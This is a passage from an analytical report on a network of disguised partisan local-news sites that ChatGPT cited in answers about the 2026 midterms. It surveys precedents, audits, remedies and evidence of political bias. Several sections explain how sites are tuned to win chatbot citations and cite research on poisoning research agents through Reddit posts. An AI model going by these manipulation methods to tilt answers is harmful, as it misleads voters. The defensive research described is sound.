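The 51 sites on the Democratic side all named a Florida company, Local Report Inc., as their operator. Much of their content came from six writers at *The American Independent*, a progressive publication launched by the Democratic operative David Brock and partly funded by the nonprofit arm of American Bridge. Marcus (2022) reports in *Democratic operatives running ‘pink slime’ network of fake local news sites* that the publication called Local Report a "partner" that used its freely available articles. The publication also said it was expanding because misinformation grows where local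 outlets close. A defender of the 37 sites could make the same argument about races that no newspaper covers.

The California Courier never named an owner, although its Facebook page said, "Our mission is transparency." Journalists inferred its backers from small clues. One of its writers described himself as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, which has ties to a conservative donors' club in Orange County. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* reports that the foundation also promoted a documentary on Facebook an hour before the Courier did. None of the people or organizations involved answered questions, so the connection is probable but unproven.

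The closest Republican counterpart in 2026 came from One Nation, a nonprofit that works with Senate Republicans' main super PAC. Its site Alaska Navigator claimed to offer "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and praised Senator Dan Sullivan. Its domain was registered on 20 March, but the site carried an article dated January, and the source code linked that article to a tool for generating fake content. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* found five similar sites, in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and New Hampshire.

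Three weeks later, *Senate GOP's fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (Legum, 2026) described another site, the North Carolinian, which the super PAC itself controlled. The site tied former governor Roy Cooper to a killing in South Carolina that had nothing to do with him. Nobody has reported anything comparable on the 37 sites.

### Russian sites in chatbots' answers

Chatbots were already citing imitation local papers in 2024. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, had created 167 sites with names like the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which spread false stories that served Russian interests. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 19 of these stories.

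*Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi 2024) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 181 of 570 answers, or 32%, and added a warning in 29 of those 181. NewsGuard asked about each story as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request for help in spreading it. The 32% combines all three and shouldn't be compared with NPR's 51%, because NPR counted citations in answers to questions a voter might ask about an election, while NewsGuard counted repetitions of falsehoods about invented events.

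NewsGuard's more recent tests still find the problem, though they do not form a clean trend:

- In March 2025, ten chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, another pro-Kremlin network, about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).
- In August 2025, leading chatbots spread false claims on news topics of all kinds 35% of the time, NewsGuard (2025) found.
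- In January 2026, the figure for 11 chatbots was above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).
- In August 2026, ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time, as Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported. A chatbot that declines to answer also fails this test.

The newest figure for Russian claims covers only Anthropic's Claude. In late April 2026, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers (15%) to prompts written like those of typical users, and it cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) calls this a sharp increase, because Claude had cited such sources only 4% of the time in earlier tests. But three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so the increase could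 be due to chance.

Chatbots can cite unreliable sources even when those sources' ownership is public knowledge. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy.

The Russian cases show that the operator of the 37 sites did not discover a new weakness. But those cases do little to support the argument that the network was ordinary campaigning, because few people would describe Dougan's sites that way.

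### What changes when a chatbot reads the site

The biggest practical change is that the operator no longer needs to buy ads to reach people. One Nation spent roughly $33,000 to $46,000 per site on Meta ads. Each ad had to carry a notice naming who paid for it, and Popular Information used those notices to find the sites. The 37 sites reached ChatGPT's users without any known advertising, so there was no payment notice for a voter to see or a reporter to follow. A site that ranked high in Google without paying would have the same advantage, but NPR found none of the 37 on Google's first page.

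Other investigators have worked from much weaker evidence of promotion. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston examined Acutus, an AI-written news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. X users had shared its articles only four times, but about half of that activity came from the president of one public relations firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the firm's clients included a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president. The evidence that the super PAC funded Acutus is circumstantial, and there would have been even less of it without those few shares.

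Rival campaigns also have a harder time noticing, because there is no public record of ChatGPT's answers like Meta's searchable library of political ads. In a test by the research company Caucus AI, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. The Straits Times quotes the company's warning that candidates can insert information "without anyone on the other side watching". Campaigns can monitor some of these answers with tools such as CampSight, which put the same questions to chatbots every day, but a candidate for city council may not know about them or be able to afford them.

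Chatbots also reduce the need for a site to look like a real newspaper. The 51 Local Report sites carried sports results, and One Nation's Peach State Post copied an Atlanta television station's entire article, presumably because human visitors expect a newspaper to contain news. The Kalamazoo Beacon covered only one subject, but it didn't have to convince a suspicious reader browsing the site if ChatGPT was going to pick out one page and summarize it.

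Looking around the sites themselves may not have protected readers much. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed people real local news sites and Metric Media sites, and gave some of them a tip sheet on what to check. The Markup reports that even those with the tip sheet did not strongly prefer the real sites. If readers can't tell the difference when they see the page, they lose less when a chatbot reads it for them. But Metric Media's sites contained many routine stories based on public data, which made them harder to recognize than a site with 16 articles about one politician.

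A chatbot can also vouch for a source, which an ad in a Facebook feed can't do. In NewsGuard's 2024 test, one chatbot said that a site in Dougan's network had "a reputation for accuracy". In one state that GPS Impact studied, AI answers cited a candidate's campaign ad as a factual source about the opponent's economic policy. So a chatbot can remove the partisan context even from an ad that doesn't hide its source, and disguising the source makes that context even harder to recover.

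### Whether precedent excuses concealment

A Democrat could argue that it would be foolish to give up a method that Republicans were using in the same election. This explains why a supporter might have built the network, but it does little to justify it, because a voter misled by one side gains nothing when the other side misleads voters too. The two efforts also did not balance each other, since One Nation's sites were about Senate races, while the 37 sites concentrated on the House and on state and local offices.

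Campaign sites that imitate news sites have long been legal, but they have not been widely accepted as fair. In 2014 a spokesman for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee attacked the earlier Republican sites as "fake news sites", The Spokesman-Review reported. A lawyer quoted in the Campaign Legal Center's *NRCC Launches Fake News Sites to Attack Democratic Candidates* said that imitating a news site did not in itself raise any campaign finance issue.

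Most of the precedents also disclosed more than the network appears to have. The 2014 sites carried a box saying the Republican committee had paid for them. The Alaska Navigator named One Nation in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. The Local Report sites named a company, and most Metric Media sites disclosed that they published under license from its foundation. Of the American examples in the table, only the California Courier did not name anyone behind it.

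Nobody has claimed the 37 sites, whereas Lloyd, American Bridge and CampSight's developers all described their work to reporters, and the Republican committee publicly defended its imitation news sites. Fear of harassment aside, someone who considered this ordinary campaigning would normally have less reason to hide it. In October, the usual practice was still much more modest. The Jerusalem Post quotes Meg Schwenzfeier of Caucus AI as saying that campaigns had focused this year on getting their own websites into chatbots' answers.

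### Where an optimized campaign site ends

Renée DiResta distinguishes between optimizing a message and posing as a news outlet, and that distinction fits these cases well. Optimization alone cannot distinguish an honest site from a disguised one, because both can use the same questions and answers and allow the same crawlers.

Even an aggressive campaign to manipulate a search engine can leave it clear who wrote the content. In 2006 the liberal blogger Chris Bowers organized a campaign to push unflattering articles about some 50 Republican candidates up Google's rankings. He asked other bloggers to link to the same articles repeatedly, because Google treated links as a sign of importance, according to ABC News' *Google Bombing Politicians*. The articles were real newspaper reports, and Zeller's *A New Campaign Tactic* quotes Bowers as saying, "We wanted actual news reports." The campaign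 misled Google about how much interest the articles had attracted, but readers who clicked on one still got an independent reporter's work.

Lloyd's questions and answers were on his campaign website, so unlike a disguised site, they did not mislead readers about who was speaking or what he stood to gain. AI answers also used pages titled "What Voters Need to Know" from both Democratic Senate campaigns in Texas. The campaigns did not link to these pages prominently, and apparently used them to pass their preferred messages to allies. The pages were hard to find, but anyone who opened one could see which campaign had published it.

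A campaign can follow some standard advice either openly or deceptively. CampSight suggested that Lloyd post threads on Reddit. A candidate who does so by name is campaigning openly, but a staff member who poses as an undecided neighbor is doing what the Beacon did on a small scale. Visigent's paid placements would raise the same problem if the websites that accepted them did not label them as advertising.

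A disclosure also has to be consistent with the rest of the page. One Nation named itself at the bottom of the Alaska Navigator, but a reader who saw only "independent news" at the top would still have been wrong about the source. An anonymous blog that openly campaigns for a candidate is less misleading, because its readers know which side it is on. The openly partisan sites among the 37 resemble such a blog, except that they also hid their connection to one another.

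The ten sites posing as local news cross this line. The Beacon could have kept its stories and its optimization for chatbots and still been an ordinary campaign website if it had named its sponsor at the top and stopped calling itself a source of reporting on Kalamazoo.

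## Whether OpenAI should have kept the sites out of its answers

The operator disguised the Kalamazoo Beacon as a local paper, but ChatGPT selected it from its search results and cited it to users.

Critics regard a citation as a recommendation. ChatGPT cites only a few of the pages its search returns, and in their view OpenAI is responsible for the quality of that selection, much as an editor is responsible for the sources in a news story. Two NewsGuard analysts made a similar case in Politico Magazine in September, writing that voters are "unknowingly being served partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Washington Post that it can be easy to get chatbots to rely on what "some random person publishes on an AI-generated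 website" (Duncan and Schaul, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, 2026).

OpenAI leaves more of the responsibility to the reader. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told NPR that ChatGPT's search links to varied sources to let users "make their own judgements". Evans also said that OpenAI acts on problems that people report to it.

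There is a serious argument for letting readers judge the sites themselves. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge a user in some direction. Most of the 37 sites were openly partisan, and a voter might want to see their arguments. If OpenAI removed sites for supporting Democrats, it would be deciding which side's arguments its users could find.

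But this is an argument for citing partisan sources, and the complaint about the Beacon is that it was disguised. OpenAI could refuse to cite any site that poses as a newspaper, whichever party it supports. Readers also can't judge a source well unless they know what it is, and chatbots rarely tell them. NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots 168 questions, and only one answer noted that a source was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text cited only partisan sites posing as local news, although the source list at the end included other sources.

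### What OpenAI's election policy covers

OpenAI updated its election policy on 20 October, two days before NPR began its test. ChatGPT now shows information about registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI bans political ads from its platform and forbids people to use its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale. If a user asks for a picture of election interference, ChatGPT draws a cartoon instead of a realistic image.

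News of OpenAI's election "war room" came out on 28 October. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that its official name is the Election Operations Center and that it would stay active until all the votes were counted. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it brought together company teams to respond to new problems and enforce OpenAI's policies. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the center focused on keeping OpenAI's models from going rogue and stopping people from using them in breach of the company's terms.

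Most of these measures cover how people use OpenAI's tools or find out where and when to vote, and do little about a political website that ChatGPT finds through search. A campaign could not have bought an ad telling ChatGPT's users that Sean McCann had the most detailed plan on affordability, but ChatGPT told them so for free and linked to the Beacon.

If the operator wrote the articles with ChatGPT, it broke OpenAI's rule against campaign messages at scale, but OpenAI's rules for users did not apply if it used another company's model. For search, OpenAI promises in its policy only to keep refining how ChatGPT presents helpful information with links.

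### What changed after outsiders complained

OpenAI's promise to act on complaints had mixed results. When NPR repeated a query after receiving Evans's reply, ChatGPT still cited the Beacon. Bot Mutiny reports that it is unclear what OpenAI had changed.

A complaint from The Washington Post seems to have had more effect. After The Post gave OpenAI its test results, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4% in the next round of tests. OpenAI's statement to The Post included the same sentence about taking action that Evans gave NPR.

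OpenAI may not deserve all the credit for that drop. Ballotpedia stopped blocking ChatGPT from its site the same week The Post contacted OpenAI. Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, told The Post that faulty security settings had caused the block. The research company Caucus AI discovered the block in October while testing chatbots, and also found that they relied heavily on AI-generated sites for answers about the midterms. Caucus AI's founders have partisan ties because they led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, but Graves confirmed the block.

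Ballotpedia, one of the main independent sources on American candidates, mistakenly blocked ChatGPT for part of the autumn, possibly including the period of NPR's test. Without the block, ChatGPT might have cited Ballotpedia instead of the network in some answers. OpenAI could have noticed that ChatGPT was failing to open such a prominent site.

Acting on complaints also works only if somebody finds the sites in time. VisionHeight described the network a month after the operator set it up, and NPR's story appeared four days before the election. Journalists and security firms are unlikely to check ChatGPT's answers about many city council races. OpenAI can more easily search those answers for websites that are a few weeks old and suddenly appear as sources on an election.

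Blaming OpenAI for failing to recognize the Beacon in its first weeks would be harsh, but ChatGPT kept citing the site after NPR had pointed it out, which is much harder to defend.

### Google's ranking systems

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the company's AI features are built on its search ranking systems, which are designed to show good content and "block spam and abuse". NPR's results are consistent with this, since neither Gemini nor Google's AI Overviews cited the network.

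But in early October at least one of the sites had got past those systems and appeared on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia. Thompson said Google detected a policy violation in that case and took "swift action". Bot Mutiny does not report which policy the site violated, whether Google acted before or after VisionHeight published its findings, or whether it acted against the other 36 sites. Google may therefore have depended on outsiders too, but its users had stopped seeing the sites by the time of NPR's test.

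Despite Gemini's perfect score on the network, NewsGuard's audit suggests that Google's systems offer only partial protection against this kind of site. NewsGuard chose 12 partisan sites posing as local news, six on each side, and asked chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Gemini cited at least one such site in 10 of its 24 answers, and ChatGPT did so in 17 of 24. Because NewsGuard matched its questions to the sites' coverage, both rates are probably higher than for election questions in general.

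### Why voting procedure is a different test

Several audits in 2026 found ChatGPT fairly reliable on elections, but most of their questions were about voting procedure, such as how to register or vote by mail. That may be why their results seem to conflict with NPR's.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI. The first, in autumn 2025, collected 497 answers about six states. The second, in January and February 2026, collected 402, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The questions covered registration, polling places, election dates, mail voting, candidates and vote counting. Researchers checked the factual claims against official state sources. ChatGPT's error rate fell from 8.2% in the first round to zero in the second.

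*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June test of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online manipulation. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 questions about procedure and five leading questions about disputed claims, such as that voting machines are vulnerable. They put every question to every model once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Seven analysts compared the procedural answers with reference answers from official sources.

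Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) covers a third study, which the Dewey Square Group conducted for a nonprofit in October. Seven chatbots gave outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

ChatGPT did well on procedure in all three studies and worse when the questions turned to candidates:

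| Study | What it asked about | ChatGPT's result |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedure | 89% of answers accurate and complete in English, 82% in Spanish |
| Dewey Square Group | Voting logistics | Wrong or outdated information about one time in ten |
| States United, second round | Voting procedure and lists of candidates | No factual errors, but 88.9% of lists of candidates for governor were incomplete |
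| NewsGuard | Candidates and issues that 12 partisan local sites had covered | 70.8% of answers cited such a site |
| NPR | Competitive House races | About half of answers cited the network |

A question about procedure usually has a correct answer, which a government office has a duty to publish. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model they tested, took 95% of its citations from government sources for questions about procedure. For questions about disputed claims, the government share fell to 66% in English, and news media accounted for 26%.

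No government office publishes a judgment on which House candidates care about affordability, so a chatbot asked about this has to use news reports, advocates' pages or the candidates' own websites. The ten sites posing as local news appeared to offer news reports. De la Fuente and colleagues found that no model tended to cite partisan sources, but their questions hardly called for such sources. They also collected their data three months before the network existed, and queried GPT-5.5 through the API instead of the consumer app.

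Errors are also easier to detect in answers about procedure. In the Dewey Square study, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th District that were later than the real ones, which anyone could confirm on the state's calendar. But an auditor who checked the facts in ChatGPT's answer about McCann might have found no errors, even if the comparison was lopsided.

Lists of candidates fall somewhere in between. Official filings show who is running, but ChatGPT rarely linked to them. States United found that, in nearly every condition it tested, no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor contained an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links.

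### Filters that researchers have tested

Filters that look for false claims or for hidden instructions to an AI would probably have missed the network, since nobody has reported finding either on the sites. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built GEO Defender, a defense against pages that are factually accurate but written to attract a chatbot's citations. In their tests, an attacker rewrites an existing page to make a chatbot more likely to cite it, without changing the facts.

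The first part of the defense is a reranker, a small model that sorts the search results before the chatbot reads the top few. Li and colleagues trained it on sets of three pages relevant to the same query: an original page, the attacker's rewritten version of it, and another honest page. They measured how training changed the position of each page d for a query q:

r(q, d) = log [P_after(d | q) / P_before(d | q)]

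P is the probability the reranker assigns to the page, before and after training. r is positive if training moved the page up and negative if it moved the page down. Training makes r higher for the two honest pages than for the rewritten one. It also keeps the two honest pages' values of r close together, so the reranker largely preserves their original order.

The second part is a set of written lessons from earlier successes and failures, which the chatbot receives along with the pages. The lessons describe signs of manipulation and cases where a page looks suspicious but is useful.

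Li and colleagues' defense, GEO Defender, cut the average success rate of attacks from 50.32% to 6.20% across seven kinds of attack and five language models. With the defense, the models still used honest evidence 94.12% as much as they did without it. Li and colleagues built it with only 36 examples.

GEO Defender might have worked less well against the network. It looks for optimization, which honest campaigns also use, and does not check whether a site is lying about being a newspaper. It could therefore have demoted the questions and answers on Dustin Lloyd's campaign website along with the Beacon's. Reranking also helps only when there are better pages to move up. If a search returns just a few pages about a city council candidate, the chatbot may read them all, whatever their order.

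Blocking a whole category of sources is a cruder approach. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested it in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a study of AI agents that write long reports from web searches. An attacker could get a product into those reports by adding a few words to a popular Reddit thread. Simple checks for unusual text did not reliably catch the attack. Removing all user-generated pages stopped it but made the reports worse. That filter would have missed the 37 sites, which had their own domains, but a ban on all small political websites could also make answers worse.

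### What other remedies would have missed

OpenAI could also judge a site by its age. A rule against citing websites less than six months old in election answers would have excluded all 37. It would also have excluded a first-time candidate's campaign site and some genuine new local news outlets. Older disguised sites like the California Courier would have passed, and an operator who knew the rule could get around it by registering domains in the spring.

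Requiring sites to name their owners would have excluded any of the 37 that named nobody. However, the Local Report sites named a company and still looked like independent newspapers. Domain registries usually withhold the buyer's name, so OpenAI would often have to trust a site's own statement of who owns it. The rule would also exclude bloggers who stay anonymous for fear of harassment.

Searching for linked sites would have suited this case better. VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt used public records to connect the 37 sites, and OpenAI could automate much of that work and also look for sentences that recur across domains. The method would miss a disguised site with no links to others, or a network whose operator registered its domains weeks apart and varied the text. It would also flag honest newspaper chains, whose sites often share an owner and a design.

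ChatGPT could treat the linked sites as one source instead of dropping them all. A news story and an opinion article from the same operator would then not look like independent support for a candidate, and the Beacon could still have appeared in the answer.

Labels are the remedy that best fits OpenAI's argument that users should judge sources for themselves. ChatGPT could note that every article on the Beacon is about one candidate and that the site does not name its backers. OpenAI would not need to decide who counts as a journalist, a question the Federal Election Commission has struggled with. But ChatGPT might still have ranked McCann first, and some users would not have read the label.

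The Washington Post's tests show how easily users could miss a warning. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. Most guides warned that they could be wrong or suggested checking a state website, but often below hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect text. Jevin West, co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that such disclaimers have limited effect. He thought the separate links to trusted partners under ChatGPT's and Claude's answers were a step in the right direction.

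OpenAI could instead make ChatGPT rely on a list of preferred election sources. Its partnerships with Democracy Works and the Associated Press do this for voting procedure and results, respectively, but neither covers candidates' positions. For a city council race, a strict list might leave ChatGPT with no sources, and the list would have to include the candidates' own websites to be of much use.

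Preferred sources also help only if the chatbot uses them. Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships did not prevent serious errors. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot. It also put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a small website whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Amazon said it designed Alexa to draw on established sources such as Ballotpedia, but Alexa listed a New York Senate seat that was not up for election.

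Refusing to answer is the most cautious remedy, but ChatGPT would still have cited the network in at least 12 of its answers to NPR if it had declined the same seven questions as Gemini. To keep the sites out by refusal alone, OpenAI would have had to block many more questions, including reasonable ones about what candidates plan to do.

Voters can lose guidance when a company changes how its AI answers election questions. Around 2 February, during States United's second round of tests, Google's AI began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of answers that directed voters to their state's official election site fell from 55.6% to zero, because the new format had no text to direct them.

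Refusals are also easy to get around. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, it linked her to voter guides and described each race in detail.

ChatGPT could answer the parts of a question that its sources support and decline the rest. For Michigan's 4th District, it could have listed the candidates, linked to their campaign websites, and explained that it had not found enough independent reporting to rank them on affordability. That would still have told voters something about the race, without treating the Beacon's 16 articles as evidence that McCann had the better plan.

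## Whether the case shows that ChatGPT favors Democrats

Smith, writing on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, warned that voters who ask ChatGPT about candidates "may be getting political pitches dressed up as local reporting." In his opening, he objected that political material was presented as local news and said that this helped Democrats, but he did not accuse OpenAI of wanting them to win.

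Other conservatives had already accused chatbots of political bias. Earlier in 2026, Fox News reported complaints from the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group that monitors the press. Its president, David Bozell, called chatbots "the next phase of media bias", and a vice president, Dan Schneider, said they "disproportionately rely on left-wing media". Fox News added that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have deep ties to the Democratic Party. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to favor any ideology or candidate.

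The article's main example was Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Fox News had just reported on crude posts from his deleted Reddit account, and it asked three chatbots for the latest major developments involving him. Gemini listed four favorable developments and then mentioned "scrutiny" of his online past. Claude left out the newest controversy. ChatGPT said Platner's old posts were back at the center of the campaign, but it described them as material for Republican attacks. Its first linked source was behind a paywall.

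These answers may well have been too favorable to Platner. But Fox News doesn't describe an equivalent question about a Republican with a recent scandal, so the example can't show whether the chatbots would have treated a Republican differently.

### Three different claims

People who say that ChatGPT favors Democrats may mean that the model itself would rank or describe a Democrat more favorably than a Republican even if it had equally good pages about both. They may instead mean that its sources lean left, so an impartial model would still write a slanted answer. Or they may mean that anyone who supplies suitable pages can tilt the answers, and that the supplier here supported Democrats.

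The complaints in the Fox News article are about different things. Schneider's is about sources. Malia Marks, a doctoral student at Cambridge, complained about the model, writing in the *New York Post* that ChatGPT had warned her that publishing there would damage her credibility. Another complaint fits none of the three claims well. The Media Research Center reported that ChatGPT insisted in January that nobody named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated, although a gunman had killed the conservative activist the previous September. ChatGPT may have answered without searching the web, in which case the error would have nothing to do with Kirk's politics.

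NPR's test cannot distinguish between the three claims. By Bot Mutiny's account, NPR asked about competitive House races, and in ten of them the network had a site promoting the Democrat. Both a model biased toward Democrats and a neutral model that used whatever its search returned would have cited those sites. To tell the two apart, NPR would also have needed to ask about races where similar sites promoted Republicans, and Bot Mutiny doesn't mention any such questions. The Republican side also had disguised sites, including One Nation's, but they covered Senate races.

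### Evidence about the model

Separate evidence suggests that ChatGPT's answers lean left on contested issues. In mid-2026, The Washington Post put political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Gab's Arya, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides, according to Hindi's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

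According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance, which suggests that at least part of the slant comes from how the models write rather than from the pages they read.

In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited the network and Gemini never did. ChatGPT also argued from the left more often than Gemini, which was more balanced. A political preference in ChatGPT could explain the difference in citations, but so could Google's spam filtering. And a model that gives mostly left-leaning arguments about tax policy will not necessarily choose a Democrat's pages over a Republican's when it picks sources.

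Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a much larger study, reports a 90% chance that a leading chatbot's answer about the midterms has a material flaw. Experts judged 12,542 responses on politics and other news topics. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often answers are partisan or show which party benefits.

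### Evidence about the sources

Schneider's complaint about left-wing sources has some support. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified the political leaning of the news outlets that AI search systems cited. Of the sources cited by OpenAI's models, 85.2% were in the center, 14.5% leaned left and 0.3% leaned right.

However, this imbalance does not explain NPR's results well. Google's models cited left-leaning outlets even more often, at 26.3%, against 0.8% for right-leaning ones. If ChatGPT had cited the network because of a general tilt toward left-leaning sources, Gemini should have cited it at least as often. Both companies have changed their systems since 2025, so the comparison is only suggestive.

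A count of citations also can't show whether a model received right-leaning pages but didn't cite them, or never received them. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that DuckDuckGo and Bing return more right-leaning sources than Google does. The choice of search provider can therefore shift a chatbot's sources left or right before the model processes any pages.

Queries worded in right-leaning terms returned more left-leaning sources than neutral or left-leaning queries did. A conservative who asks about an issue in conservative terms may therefore see more left-leaning sources than a liberal does, and could reasonably blame the chatbot.

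Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, kept the questions the same and changed the party. They wrote 20 questions about policy and ideology and asked them about five American and nine Japanese parties, in English and Japanese respectively. Each question went five times to a model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which produced 4,200 answers in all. The researchers then sorted the citations by who had published the page:

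| Model | Citations to the party's own site, Japan | Citations to the party's own site, US |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini | 60.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude | 60.9% | 28.1% |

The models were the same in both countries, so the gap must come from the language or from what people in each country publish. The Libertarian Party and the Constitution Party, both small American parties, had the least outside coverage to draw on, and more than 90% of OpenAI's citations about them went to the party's own website. Gemini and Claude relied more on pages that anyone can publish.

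Mochizuki and colleagues did not classify sources as left or right, so their study cannot show that any model favors Democrats. It does show that the sources a model cites depend heavily on the subject of the question. A party whose website supplies nine in ten of the citations about it can largely determine the model's answer, as the operator of the pro-Democrat websites could in a race that few others covered.

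### Evidence that anyone can tilt the answers

NewsGuard's September audit for Politico Magazine is the closest to a matched test, because its 12 disguised sites were evenly split between left and right. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the 168 answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The audit came out ten days after the operator registered the network's domains, so it almost certainly covered sites outside the network.

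The three-to-one ratio may reflect how much each side published rather than bias in ChatGPT. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more frequently during the period it examined. If they published three times as many relevant articles, articles from each side were about equally likely to be cited. Novaknown gives no article counts, so the reported figures can't confirm this or rule it out.

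The two percentages also combine all seven chatbots. ChatGPT cited partisan sites more often than the others, but Novaknown does not report how ChatGPT's citations divided between left and right. Grok, which the Media Research Center praised for showing its sources, cited partisan sites in 29.2% of its answers, the lowest rate of the seven.

In The Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT and Copilot often cited The Ballot Brief, an AI-built site with no known connection to Democrats. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI agents to compile dossiers on thousands of candidates from the web. In September, The Post asked ChatGPT for a voter guide for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties, and The Ballot Brief was its top source. By Ezrick's count, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

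Werdmuller calls Ezrick "right-wing," pointing to his job as chief marketing officer of the video platform Rumble. Duncan and Schaul describe him as a tech veteran who held senior roles at Google, Zoom and Rumble, and don't say which party he supports. In their companion article, Schaul and Duncan add that Rumble powers President Trump's Truth Social.

A former employer is weak evidence of someone's views, and weaker evidence that what he publishes is slanted. An about page under the name The Ballot Brief describes the project as nonpartisan, organized around offices, districts and public sources, and free of endorsements. The mistakes The Post found also show no obvious partisan pattern. The site credited Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile.

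Ezrick's success shows that one person can get a new site into a large share of ChatGPT's election answers without supporting Democrats. Jacob Loukota may have done something similar with Smarter.Vote, another small AI-built site, which he says AI bots have cited 1.7 million times. Neither case shows that a site promoting Republicans would do as well as the Beacon, because nobody has reported that either site promotes anyone.

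Republicans have done well in AI search when they had more usable pages of their own. In Mike Gehrke's study of the Texas Senate primaries, both Republicans controlled a larger share of the sources about themselves than either Democrat did. Velez, a researcher interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer, thinks the current tools probably benefit candidates whose views are easier to find because they speak up more in the local press and on social media, which candidates of either party can do.

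The supply of pages therefore explains the network's citations better than a preference for Democrats does. Such a preference may also have contributed, but NPR's results provide almost no evidence of one.

Members of both parties in Congress had worried about this weakness before the network existed. On 7 July, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer wrote to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Election Commission and the government's cybersecurity agency. They objected that AI models draw on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, "where anyone with an opinion can shape the narrative" (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026).

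Lawler and Gottheimer asked the agencies to coordinate their monitoring of AI threats to the midterms and to find out how AI companies test for political bias. They had written to the companies that spring and concluded from the replies that voluntary safeguards were not enough. In their letter to the agencies, they did not say which party the bias helps. The figures they cited, including one that 13% of AI answers were biased, come from research on the 2024 election, so they describe models that companies have since replaced.

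### A matched experiment

To find out whether ChatGPT prefers Democrats, researchers would need pages that are identical except for the candidate and party they support. They could invent the candidates and districts, so that the model had learned nothing about them in training and no voter could be misled. They would write one set of articles in the style of the Beacon and make a second copy with the parties swapped. The model would then answer the same question with different sets of pages:

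| Pages the model receives | Result if it prefers Democrats | Result if it only follows the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Articles for the Democrat only | Democrat ahead | Democrat ahead |
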